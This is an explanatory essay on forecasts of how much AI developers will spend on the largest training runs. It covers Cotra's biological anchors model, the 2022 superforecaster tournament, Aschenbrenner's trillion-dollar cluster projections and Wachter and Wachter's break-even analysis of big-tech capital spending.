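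Some of these diminishing returns arise because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. Going from 74% to 91% eliminates about two-thirds of the failures, which could be worth a great deal to someone who has to check every program by hand. It would not be worth a trillion dollars by any ordinary estimate, but the curve alone does not show where between $100 million and a trillion dollars the returns stop covering the cost. Lohn conceded that small improvements might prove especially valuable.

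Lohn also saw signs that developers and users had begun to lose interest in larger models. GPT-2 came about 250 days after GPT-1, GPT-3 about 500 days after GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 1,000 days after GPT-3. In June 2023 OpenAI was not training GPT-5. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the two most popular language models in July 2023 had 110 million and 561 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the largest models, and each had over 40 million downloads a month. The smallest version of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, had 25 times as many downloads as the largest. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* concludes that "it seems that demand for the largest models is slowing."

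The downloads don't support a conclusion that broad. Small models run on a single chip, which makes them the obvious choice for people who have to supply their own hardware. As Lohn acknowledged, the most capable models were not available for download, so the figures leave out everyone who was paying OpenAI to use GPT-4, and those are the customers who matter for a forecast of training budgets.

Epoch AI's estimate of how the cost of the largest training runs had grown was better evidence of a slowdown. Epoch AI considered the estimate consistent with Lohn and Musser's prediction, but warned that the very expensive AlphaGo programs came early in the series and made later growth look slower than it was.

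### Products as a retreat from scale

Lohn and Musser did notice that AI companies had begun to sell products. GPT-4 was slow to arrive, and they suggested that OpenAI had turned from training a bigger model to adapting GPT-3 for "financially viable products" such as Codex, which writes computer code. They expected AI companies to keep shifting from training large models to deploying them.

Lohn and Musser treated training larger models and building applications as alternatives, but a company can use revenue from applications to pay for training. They observed that adapting a general model to a new task takes far less computing than training it, so many applications can share the original investment. If ten products split the cost of a $2 billion run equally, each has to contribute only $200 million, so adding products makes a larger run easier to afford. Lohn and Musser mentioned this sharing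 only as a way to manage with scarce compute.

They treated the cost of running finished models similarly. In an endnote, they cited Nvidia's claim that running models accounts for 80% to 90% of the computing in AI applications. They took this as a further reason for pessimism, because it raises a model's total cost and leaves fewer chips for training. Both effects are real, but companies run models that much because people use them, and when those people pay, running the models also brings in revenue.

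A commenter on the 2021 forum post had already asked what revenue anyone had earned to cover GPT-3's cost, which the post put at $5 million to $12 million, and argued that AI would have to pay for itself before it could take off. Epoch AI's 2023 study also recommended research into AI revenue, to help show how much developers were willing to spend.

In *Scaling AI*, Lohn estimated that the cost of running a model grows roughly with the square root of its training cost, so a model that costs a hundred times as much to train costs ten times as much to run. For a GPT-4 that cost $100 million to train, the formula gives about $0.24 per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text. OpenAI charged $0.12, so it would have lost money on every answer. Lohn then lowered the estimate to about $0.04 to account for savings that companies were probably making. With a margin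 of $0.08 per thousand tokens, OpenAI would recover the $100 million after selling 1.25 trillion tokens, if it had no other expenses.

Lohn also saw a threat to that income from cheap copies. Researchers at Stanford had used a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT's output to train Alpaca, a small model that human judges rated about as highly as ChatGPT. If copying costs so little, rivals can undercut the company that paid for the large model before it recoups its investment, which gives investors good reason to keep the next training budget small. Later tests showed that Alpaca had picked up ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge, but newer methods then narrowed the gap again, so at the end of 2023 Lohn considered it an open question how well such copying could work.

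## The case for 1% of GDP as a distant limit, and the forecasters who expected less

Carey expected training costs to run into a limit within a few years, as did Lohn and Musser. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set the limit at 1% of GDP and thought spending would take about two decades to reach it. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) introduced a model of when somebody could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. For several years it was the standard model in discussions of AI timelines, and both its supporters and critics argued about how much anyone would spend.

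### Spending in the biological anchors model

Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called biological anchors, to estimate how much compute a transformative model would need. According to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to her work, the central estimates run from about 10<sup>28</sup> to about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. The lowest is based on the computation in one human brain from birth to age 32, and the highest on the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved.

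How much compute someone can afford depends on the price of compute and on willingness to spend. Willingness to spend is the most that any actor would pay for the final training run in a given year, excluding salaries and preliminary experiments. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years.

Cotra expected willingness to spend to reach $1 billion by 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040. After that, it could rise to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. The table fills in the years between by assuming steady growth from 2025 until spending reaches the cap, though Cotra's own curve bends more gradually. The table uses 2020 dollars and a 2020 US GDP of about $21 trillion.

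| Year | Willingness to spend on one run | 1% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $240 billion |
| 2030 | $4.6 billion | $280 billion |
| 2040 | $100 billion | $380 billion |
| 2045 | $440 billion | $440 billion |
| 2050 | $510 billion | $510 billion |

Carey's ceiling for a government was also 1% of GDP, but the 2018 trend would have reached it by about 2023. Cotra's date is about twenty years later because her figures for 2025 to 2040 rise tenfold every seven and a half years, rather than every 13 to 15 months as in the 2018 trend.

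The model is less sensitive to the limit than Carey's forecast was to the trend. If spending had stopped for good at $1 billion, a run that would have cost $100 billion in 2040 would have to wait until cheaper chips and better algorithms had cut its cost a hundredfold. At Cotra's rates that takes seven to nine years, a real delay but a small one compared with the range of dates that the anchors allow. In the model, the probability that the necessary compute becomes affordable before 2050 is about 47%. The limit therefore mainly affects the later half of the forecast, when affordable compute grows about 1.4-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold.

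### The billion-dollar run

Cotra estimated that the most expensive published training run so far had cost about $1 million. That run trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. To reach $1 billion in five years, spending would have to double ten times, or once every six months.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's reasons for expecting this. Cotra thought that the pace matched the recent growth in spending and that companies such as Google could afford it. She also believed there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run with only promising research results or a modest commercial benefit to show for it. Reaching $1 billion would then take about another threefold increase, for which a company would presumably want better evidence of a return.

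Cotra also forecast that somebody would probably complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. These forecasts were hard to check because companies might publish their runs long after completing them, or never. She guessed that companies had already trained unpublished models costing two to eight times as much as AlphaStar. The largest published run of 2020, which produced GPT-3, cost far less than $20 million.

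Cotra based her belief about the recent pace of spending partly on OpenAI's 2018 trend, which was too steep. In August 2022, she said the forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2025 now seemed "a little less likely" to come true, because a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard. In the same update she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, so her other revisions far outweighed her doubt about spending.

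### $100 billion from company finances

For the period after 2025, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it had already completed a billion-dollar run and had a chance of training a transformative model. She started with cash, which a small number of executives could decide to spend. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion.

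The next source was debt. These companies each had a market value of close to $1 trillion, roughly ten times their cash. Cotra thought a company probably couldn't borrow much more than its market value for one risky venture, but might be able to borrow 10% to 50% of it.

The money would have to pay for the whole project, including staff, data and smaller experiments. Cotra estimated that projects in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times as much as their final training run. She expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10, because companies have more reason to economise on everything else when the final run is expensive.

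| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in hand | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Borrowing against $1 trillion of market value | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| Available for the whole project | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| Project cost divided by final-run cost | 10 | 2 |
| Available for the final run | $15 billion | $300 billion |

Cotra's $100 billion is somewhat above the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale. She had reason to choose a higher figure, because she expected these companies to become a larger share of the economy by 2040 if AI kept improving, and to be able to borrow more. Growth from $1 billion in 2025 would be a hundredfold in fifteen years, or a doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two.

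Later evidence supports the ratio. Cottier and colleagues' combined estimates of staff and experiment costs imply that a whole project costs roughly two to eight times as much as its final training run.

Companies have also started to borrow on a large scale. Fortune reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft issued about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, three times as much as in 2020, to cover the gap between their capital expenditure and the cash their businesses generated. The five companies' total is near the bottom of the range Cotra considered possible for one company. The bonds also paid for data centres that will serve many models and customers over several years, so they show that lenders will finance AI, but not that they would put such sums into a single training run. However, Cotra's estimate includes only reserves and debt, and these companies could also spend the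 cash they earn each year.

The $100 billion figure is based on how much a company could raise and on the prospect of a large gain, which Cotra called "an enormous incentive". It does not draw on research budgets or megaprojects. Cotra did not estimate the gain but assumed it would be large enough for a company to use most of the money it could get, so $100 billion is closer to a limit on financing than to an estimate of what a training run would be worth.

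### How Cotra arrived at 1% of GDP

Cotra used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme only to set the cap. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, explained the reasoning in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*. Judging by the two projects, a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. Since transformative AI would probably be worth more, economically and strategically, Cotra raised this to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. If the whole project costs five times as much as the final training run, the run can cost 1% of GDP.

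In 2020 dollars, this means a project of more than $1 trillion with a final run of about $210 billion. Carey also allowed a government 1% of GDP for a single experiment, but did not subtract the project's other costs from that amount, so Cotra's cap assumes a national effort about five times as large as Carey's. Without the upward adjustment, the historical figures would give 3% of GDP for the project and 0.6%, or about $125 billion, for the run.

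The cap fits oddly with the rest of the argument, which limits spending up to 2040 by a company's finances and after that by what a government might spend in a national emergency or a race for prestige. A company that spent 5% of US GDP on one project would need to be far larger relative to the economy than any technology company was in 2020, or to have the government as a partner. This doesn't make the cap wrong as an outer limit, since Cotra was allowing for eighty years of growth, but spending could easily level off well below it.

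Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) discussed Cotra's cap together with Carey's forecast and the warnings of Thompson and colleagues. Heim concluded that spending could not keep rising at the current rate but could still rise much further, perhaps to 1% of US GDP. In 2020, 1% of GDP was about 200,000 times the cost of AlphaStar's training run, so growth in spending could slow sharply and still continue for decades. Heim added that nobody knew how much of the past growth in compute came from higher spending and how much from better hardware, such as the move from general-purpose processors to GPUs. If hardware accounted for more of it, spending had been rising more slowly than Carey assumed and would take longer to reach any limit.

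### Objections to the spending forecast

Shah liked the model and adopted most of it, but thought the spending figures were "closer to upper bounds" than to predictions. If a whole project cost ten times as much as its final run, a $1 billion run would mean a $10 billion project. That was about 40% of Google's yearly research budget of $26 billion. Over a four-year project, it was 10% of the research budget and 2% of Google's total spending. Shah found this remarkably high for something expected within five years, though he did not rule it out.

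The calculation depends heavily on the ratio of the project's total cost to the cost of its final run. If that ratio were only two, the project would cost $2 billion, or 2% of the research budget over four years, which hardly seems extravagant. Shah also assumed the budget would stay at its current level and acknowledged that the company might not classify the spending as research at all. Both points weaken the comparison, and they also weaken Carey's private ceiling.

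Another commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* thought the outcome would depend on competition. If AI companies could keep rivals out, they would earn large profits, reinvest them in better models and easily spend more than $1 billion on a training run. If rivals could quickly copy each product, profits would disappear and investment might stall. In that case, "the first $100m run that fails to turn a profit" could be the last. The commenter had once favoured the optimistic case but was becoming less sure, and considered OpenAI's profits from GPT-3 an important test. Cotra replied that the industry could end up anywhere between perfect competition and monopoly, but that a few large companies were the most likely result.

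This objection is broader than Shah's because it concerns whether spending pays for itself, and Google's 2020 research budget is little evidence either way. Profitability also affects both of Cotra's later steps, since a company that loses money on large runs will find it hard to borrow hundreds of billions for the next one.

Some critics thought the cap was too low. Vaniver, a regular contributor to the forum where Cotra published the draft, pointed out that companies like Alphabet operate worldwide, so their limit might depend on the world economy instead of the largest national one. That would raise the cap about fourfold. Cotra had considered using world output, but would then have chosen a smaller percentage, because she expected people to coordinate less well globally than at the scale of a nation. She chose national GDP because it offered more historical comparisons.

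The choice of cap matters less than it seems to. If chips and algorithms keep improving at Cotra's rates, a milestone too expensive under the old cap would arrive only a little over two years sooner with a cap four times as high.

In the same exchange, Cotra said the megaproject comparison was a substitute for a better calculation that nobody had yet done. That calculation would use estimates of the economic gain from a transformative model, the share of it that the developer could keep, and the size of the leading company over time to work out how much a rational company should invest. Vaniver replied that companies might spend more than that, for instance if a rich owner paid for AI out of a philanthropy or exploration budget. Cotra thought they were more likely to spend less, because the gain could be unprecedented while the capital they could raise was limited.

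*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn, shows how one can reach much earlier dates than Cotra's without assuming higher spending. Hobbhahn argued that a transformative model would need less compute than Cotra thought and that algorithms were improving faster. He also gave less weight to the anchors based on evolution and the human genome. These changes moved the median date at which the compute becomes affordable from about 2052 to 2036. His summary of the changes doesn't mention a different spending path, and his hardware forecast, which he later withdrew, was slightly more pessimistic than Cotra's. On Cotra's path, spending in 2036 is about $30 billion, less than a tenth of what 1% of GDP would be that year. Someone who accepts Hobbhahn's numbers can therefore ignore the cap, because the compute becomes affordable long before spending gets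 near it.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments in writing and answered questions on subjects from nuclear weapons to AI.

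In one question, forecasters predicted how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The institute and Hadshar compared the answers with Cotra's assumptions. Each of the main questions in the comparison had answers from 31 or 32 superforecasters. Their median spending forecast was $35 million for 2024, about $100 million for 2030 and $300 million for 2050.

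Hadshar calculated that spending would double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, or grow by less than 9% a year. Most of the forecasters' increase came early, and from 2030 to 2050 their medians double only about every 12.5 years. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2050 to cost less than a third of what Cotra expected for 2025.

Their forecasts make the dispute over the cap irrelevant. Spending that started at $35 million and doubled every 8.4 years would reach about $18 billion in 2100, when 1% of US GDP would be over $2 trillion on Cotra's growth assumption. Spending would not reach 1% of GDP until late in the 22nd century.

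Hadshar also put the superforecasters' medians for spending, compute prices and algorithms into Cotra's model and kept her other assumptions. The median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. Of the inputs the tournament covered, spending growth made the largest difference. The probability that the compute would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%.

These dates come from running the model with the superforecasters' inputs. That gives transformative AI a probability of about 35% by 2070, but in a survey at the end of the tournament the superforecasters themselves gave it only 3.75%, so they probably rejected some of the model's other assumptions. The questions they answered were about the end of 2024, while Cotra's was about 2025, which explains a little of the gap between $1 billion and $35 million. The experts' forecasts were generally closer to Cotra's,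 by about a factor of ten, but few experts answered, and only five or six of them specialised in AI.

### Why the superforecasters expected so little

Several teams saw no recent growth in training costs to extrapolate. One wrote that costs had seemed stuck at about $10 million for years, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, had cost about the same. Another calculated that an experiment that followed the 2018 trend would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million.

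That team cited Carey's post as evidence that the trend could not continue. Another five or six years of the trend from 2018 would bring the cost to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of the largest companies. This justifies rejecting the 2018 trend as a forecast for 2024, but not expecting a cost of $35 million. The team had already observed that the trend was over. Once costs are back at $10 million, they can grow a hundredfold and still be far below both of Carey's ceilings.

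Other reasons concerned the technology industry in 2022. Meta and Google were cutting costs, and one team thought that the days of "easy money" might be over. Another suggested that researchers had been spending heavily to show off and that companies would soon stop paying for it. Cotra had drawn a similar conclusion from the downturn but revised her forecast only slightly. The superforecasters were projecting to 2050, and a bad year for technology shares is weak evidence about spending that far ahead.

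They also gave technical reasons:

- Cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of already trained models might offset the growing size of new ones, so that costs would level off or even fall after 2030.
- Language models might run short of text. DeepMind had found in 2022 that developers were making models too large for the amount of data they used, and one team inferred that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model with which DeepMind demonstrated this.
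- Developers might build AI from many separately trained parts, so that each run stayed small while total spending grew.
- Few people thought it wise to let a run continue for more than a few months, and the size of a data centre limits how much computing fits into that time.

The argument about data was flawed because DeepMind's result implied that developers should train models of a given size on more data, which also takes more compute. A model no larger than Chinchilla can therefore cost much more to train, if the data exists. The argument about separate parts was stronger because it separates the cost of one run from total spending, so a forecaster could accept it and still expect enormous investment in AI.

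Some participants argued for higher figures because companies would spend more on developing AI as it created more value, and several rich competitors had strong incentives to do so. One or more governments might also start a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Large Hadron Collider. One forecaster predicted astronomical spending in the distant future because AI might set off an economic explosion. Carey had also allowed for this exception to the limit.

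According to the institute's summary of the teams' discussions, participants with low forecasts usually took the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier. Those with high forecasts followed Cotra and expected costs to rise quickly towards company budgets and megaproject shares of GDP. Carey in 2018 and Lohn and Musser in 2022 had used such comparisons to argue that growth would soon end. In the tournament, some forecasters took them as a reason to expect more spending, because they showed how much money was available. The lowest forecasts came from people who saw no reason for costs to change much, and did not depend on any ceiling.

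### How the forecasts held up

The $35 million forecast for the end of 2024 was probably already too low before the tournament finished. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at a cost of about $40 million, and announced the model the following March. In 2023, Hadshar judged that the forecast had already failed.

Although the superforecasters could not have known what GPT-4 cost, they could have allowed for an unannounced training run. Unpublished runs counted for the tournament question, and Cotra had argued that the most expensive run would usually be unpublished. Hadshar found no sign that the superforecasters had taken this into account. Multiplying their median by Cotra's factor of two to eight gives $70 million to $280 million. The top of that range is close to her conservative forecast of $300 million but still far below $1 billion.

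The superforecasters also underestimated growth. Someone who believed costs were about $10 million in mid-2022 and applied the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues later measured would have forecast about $90 million for the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute assessed the tournament's first results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), does not give a result for training costs, but it describes similar underestimates of AI progress. Superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 7% to 20% to the scores that AI systems reached on three tests of language models. They had given a 2.3% probability, and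 experts 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it happened.

Across all subjects, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Even their combined median did not beat the trend rule. For training costs, though, "the current trend" could have meant either OpenAI's steep curve or the several years in which costs stayed at about $10 million, and the resulting forecasts differ by a factor of thousands.

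Cotra's path looks better in retrospect, at least in its rate of growth. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander drew on a comparison John Crox made with Epoch AI's data and concluded that Cotra had been "pretty close" on willingness to spend. But the comparison covers company spending on chips and data centres, while Cotra forecast the cost of one final training run. It therefore supports her view that companies would find the money for AI, but cannot confirm the $1 billion or $100 billion figures.

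Cotra's largest error, according to Alexander, was in algorithms. She expected their efficiency to grow about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Faster algorithmic progress also makes any spending limit matter less. At Cotra's original rates, progress would take seven to nine years to make up for a budget a hundred times too small, but at the faster rate it would take little more than three.

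## The case that expected revenue sets the limit

Cotra wanted to replace the megaproject comparison with a calculation based on how much a model could earn and how much of that its developer could keep. This calculation gives no fixed ceiling. A company can spend more on a training run than its research budget, and more than any government has spent on a science project, if it expects to earn the money back by selling the results.

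### When a training run pays

A run is worth paying for if the income it adds exceeds its cost, after allowing for the delay before the income arrives:

cost of the run < A<sub>1</sub>/(1 + r) + A<sub>2</sub>/(1 + r)<sup>2</sup> + … + A<sub>n</sub>/(1 + r)<sup>n</sup>

A<sub>1</sub> is the added income in the first year minus the cost of serving customers, A<sub>2</sub> is the same for the second year, and so on until a better model replaces this one after *n* years. *r* is the yearly return that investors require. Economists call the right-hand side the present value of the income.

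Only added income counts. This excludes sales the company would have made with its old model but includes sales it would otherwise have lost to a rival. A training run can therefore pay off for its owner even if it adds little to the industry's total sales.

In an invented example, a company spends $20 billion a year on research and is considering a training run that costs $10 billion. The run would take half the research budget. If the managers never give one project more than a tenth, their limit is $2 billion, and the run costs five times that. If they treat the run as an investment instead, whether it is worth funding depends on how much the company could sell. The table assumes three years of sales, costs of 40% of sales, and a required return of 15% a year.

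| Year | Added sales | Costs of serving customers | Added income | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 billion | $3.2 billion | $4.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2 | $12 billion | $4.8 billion | $7.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 3 | $5 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Total | $25 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion | $11.6 billion |

The present value exceeds the cost by $1.6 billion, so the company should go ahead, even if it has to borrow the money. A company with a research budget of $1 billion should do the same if it can find a lender.

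The margin is thin, though. If sales are a fifth lower, the run loses about $700 million. If all sales come a year late, it barely breaks even. The run is worth starting only if the chance that the model fails and sells nothing is below about 14%.

The condition also limits the size of a run. Suppose a $5 billion run would bring in income worth $9 billion today. The company would gain $4 billion from it but only $1.6 billion from the $10 billion run, because the second $5 billion of spending adds just $2.6 billion of income. Both runs would be profitable, but the company should choose the smaller one. It should stop spending where another dollar of training would bring in less than a dollar of income, and the diminishing returns that Thompson and colleagues measured help determine that point.

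### Why megaprojects are a poor comparison

The Apollo programme had no customers, so its budget depended on how much Congress approved each year. AI companies build products and data centres to earn revenue, and growing revenue justifies further spending.

When a data centre no longer trains models, its owner can still use it to answer customers' questions or run a search engine, or rent it out. Rent and resale value count as income in the condition above, so they reduce the loss from a failed run. They help less if AI as a whole disappoints, because many owners would then try to rent out the same kind of chip at once.

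Besides using their profits, companies can raise money through debt, new shares and customers' commitments. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives examples of each from company filings. Meta raised $29.9 billion by selling bonds in November 2025. In February 2026 Oracle announced a $50 billion programme of bonds and shares to pay for data centres, and it raised $30 billion within days. Some of Oracle's customers pay for the chips in advance or bring their own. OpenAI and Claude's developer, Anthropic, have agreed to use Amazon AI chips that would draw up to seven gigawatts of power. By March 2026 Microsoft's business customers had signed contracts for $627 billion of services that it had yet to deliver. Such contracts are only as reliable as the customers, and some of the largest customers depend on investors' money themselves.

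Chips bought to serve customers can also train models, so a training run need not cover the full cost of the hardware. Suppose a company buys $40 billion of chips because it expects customers to use them, and the chips last four years, which works out to $10 billion a year. If it trains a model on a quarter of them for four months, the run uses about $830 million worth of chip time. A company without customers would have to buy that quarter for $10 billion. The company with customers does give up whatever they would have paid for those hours. Leopold Aschenbrenner noted in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* that Meta's largest training clusters contained only about 45,000 of the 350,000 advanced Nvidia chips it had bought, and that most of the others ran finished models.

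### The trillion-dollar cluster

Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published that chapter in June 2024 as part of *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He argued that companies would invest heavily in AI if they expected sufficient returns, and that every tenfold increase in spending had so far produced them. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between August 2023 and February 2024. He estimated that if revenue kept doubling every six months, one of the large technology companies would have $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. He thought this was easy to imagine, because Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers, and if a third of them paid another $100 a month for AI, that would bring in $140 billion a year.

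From this revenue and the growth of training compute, Aschenbrenner projected the following investments.

| Year | Cost of the largest training cluster | Power it needs | World investment in AI that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 gigawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
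| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

The second column gives the cost of building a cluster, which is much higher than the cost of a run. Aschenbrenner chose this measure deliberately because he thought the common figure of $100 million for GPT-4 was misleading. It covered only a few months' rent, and nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months. He put the cost of the whole cluster at about $500 million. But a run that occupies a trillion-dollar cluster for three months of a four-year life uses about $60 billion worth of it, which is three times Carey's ceiling for a company and less than a third of his ceiling for a government. Someone could therefore accept that a trillion-dollar cluster will be built and still believe that no single run would cost 1% of GDP.

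Aschenbrenner mentioned the Manhattan Project and Apollo mainly to show how small they were. He estimated that each cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak years. Between 1841 and 1850, private investors put about 40% of a year's British GDP into railways, an average of 4% a year, because they expected revenue from passengers and freight. The railways are a better precedent for AI companies than either government project, and they suggest that private investment can greatly exceed a megaproject's share of GDP when investors expect a return.

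His revenue forecast was too high for the companies that publish a figure. Microsoft's AI business had reached $37 billion a year by early 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. OpenAI came closer, at about $50 billion by the end of September. Its revenue had doubled roughly every seven months since February 2024, close to the rate he had assumed. Investment grew faster than he expected. Five American companies alone planned to spend about $755 billion in 2026, though not all of it on AI. Companies were therefore investing more and earning less from AI than he had forecast, so their spending depended even more on expected future revenue.

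He also compared GPT-4's $500 million cluster with billions of dollars in yearly revenue and concluded that the cluster had paid for itself. The comparison leaves out the costs of running the model, paying staff and preparing the next one. He had a financial interest in the forecast, because he went on to run a hedge fund that Fortune (2025) valued at $1.5 billion.

### How much the gains would justify

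Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents an economic model close to the calculation Cotra wanted. In the model, money buys computers and research, and the research makes chips and algorithms more efficient. With more compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks that people now do for pay. This automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The model finds the path of investment that maximises the present value of everything people will consume.

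Investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, about fifty times its level in early 2025, and most of it would come before AI produced much of value. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that the model's best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They explain that workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all that work, having that AI a year sooner could be worth up to $50 trillion, enough to pay for two years of investment at that level.

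Nobody invested anything like $25 trillion in 2025, and Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain why. They first assumed that AI developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, which barely changed the result. They then added uncertainty for investors, with an even chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together the two changes lowered the modeled investment to about 15% of world output, still far above the real figure. Perhaps investors expected regulation or high taxes on AI profits, or knew something the model leaves out. Epoch AI warned against treating the results as precise predictions.

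One likely reason is that the model's decision-maker is an imaginary planner who counts the gains to everybody, while a company counts only what it can charge for. If AI did $50 trillion of work a year and its developers kept a tenth of that as profit, they would have $5 trillion a year to set against their costs. *GATE* (2025) acknowledges that the planner may misrepresent a world of competing companies. The model includes no rivals who might drive prices down, so it does not estimate the share a developer could keep, which Cotra's calculation requires. GATE shows that the possible gains are large enough to justify spending far more than a research budget, but it is poor evidence about how much any company will spend.

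### What companies must expect

In June 2026 Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, published a study as working paper 35290 of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American economics research organisation. They took the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle as given and asked how productive AI would have to become for the spending to break even.

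They assumed that investors require a return of 15% a year and that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year. The last dollar a company spends on equipment must therefore earn 40 cents a year. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that spending only replaced what had worn out, the companies owned $620 billion of equipment ($155 billion ÷ 0.25).

Now suppose that productivity in the AI business rises by a factor *x*. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises by the same factor. The companies buy enough in the first year to reach the new level and then replace a quarter of the stock in each of the next three years:

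four years' spending = $620 billion × (0.25 + x − 1 + 0.75x)

The first term is the cost of replacing the old equipment that wears out in the first year, *x* − 1 is the expansion, and the last term is three years of replacement. Wachter and Wachter put spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which gives *x* = 2.7. If productivity rises by less than a factor of 2.7, the companies will have destroyed value. The required return cancels out if it stays the same, because it affects the old and new stocks equally.

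Almost half of the $2,452 billion is the estimate for 2027, for which no company had published a forecast. If the calculation stops at the end of 2026, the same reasoning applied to three years gives a factor of about 2.0. But the model also assumes that the companies buy most of the equipment at once. Real spending rose every year, which leaves them with newer equipment at the end, so Wachter and Wachter think the true factor may be higher than 2.7.

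A 2.7-fold expansion gives the companies about $1.7 trillion of equipment. If each dollar of equipment must earn 40 cents a year before depreciation, the total is about $670 billion a year, some $420 billion more than the old stock required. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The two count sales through partners differently, but together they were selling roughly $108 billion a year. That figure is before their own costs, and only part of it reaches the owners of the data centres. It also excludes what the five companies earn by using AI in advertising, search and other products. Even so, AI sales would have to grow several times over within a few years.

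Wachter and Wachter then assumed a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

These scenarios deserve less weight than the factor of 2.7. The spending data determine the size of the jumps, but Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chance because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Even the lowest scenario exceeds the estimate of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who looked at the tasks AI could perform and concluded that it would raise productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years. If he is right, the five companies are spending far too much.

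Their method shows what managers would have to believe, and that belief could be wrong. It also assumes that companies invest only when they expect to recover the money, so it can't be evidence that they do. Wachter and Wachter noted that several companies might each be building for the same customers in the hope of winning most of the market, and they repeated the calculation as though each company expected to be the only survivor. The required factor ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so even a company that expected to beat every rival would need productivity to rise sharply to justify its spending.

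### Research budgets also depend on expected returns

A defender of Carey's ceilings could object that companies also do research to make money. Amazon and Google set their 2017 research budgets with future products in mind, so those budgets already reflect what managers thought research was worth. If so, comparing a training run's cost with a research budget is another way of comparing it with expected revenue.

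A research budget is a sensible guide to next year's spending while the opportunities stay much the same. But a company that spends $20 billion on research has shown only that it did not expect enough from the next project on its list, and it might still fund a better one. When a new product appears, the same reasoning leads to a larger budget.

The distinction matters most for financing. A lender can seize a data centre if the borrower fails to pay, but a failed experiment leaves nothing to seize. Speculative research therefore depends heavily on a company's own profits, and its budget can be a real constraint. AlphaGo Zero was research of this kind, because DeepMind had no obvious way to sell a Go program. Carey's private ceiling was a reasonable limit for such runs, but it became a poor one once developers could sell access to their models.

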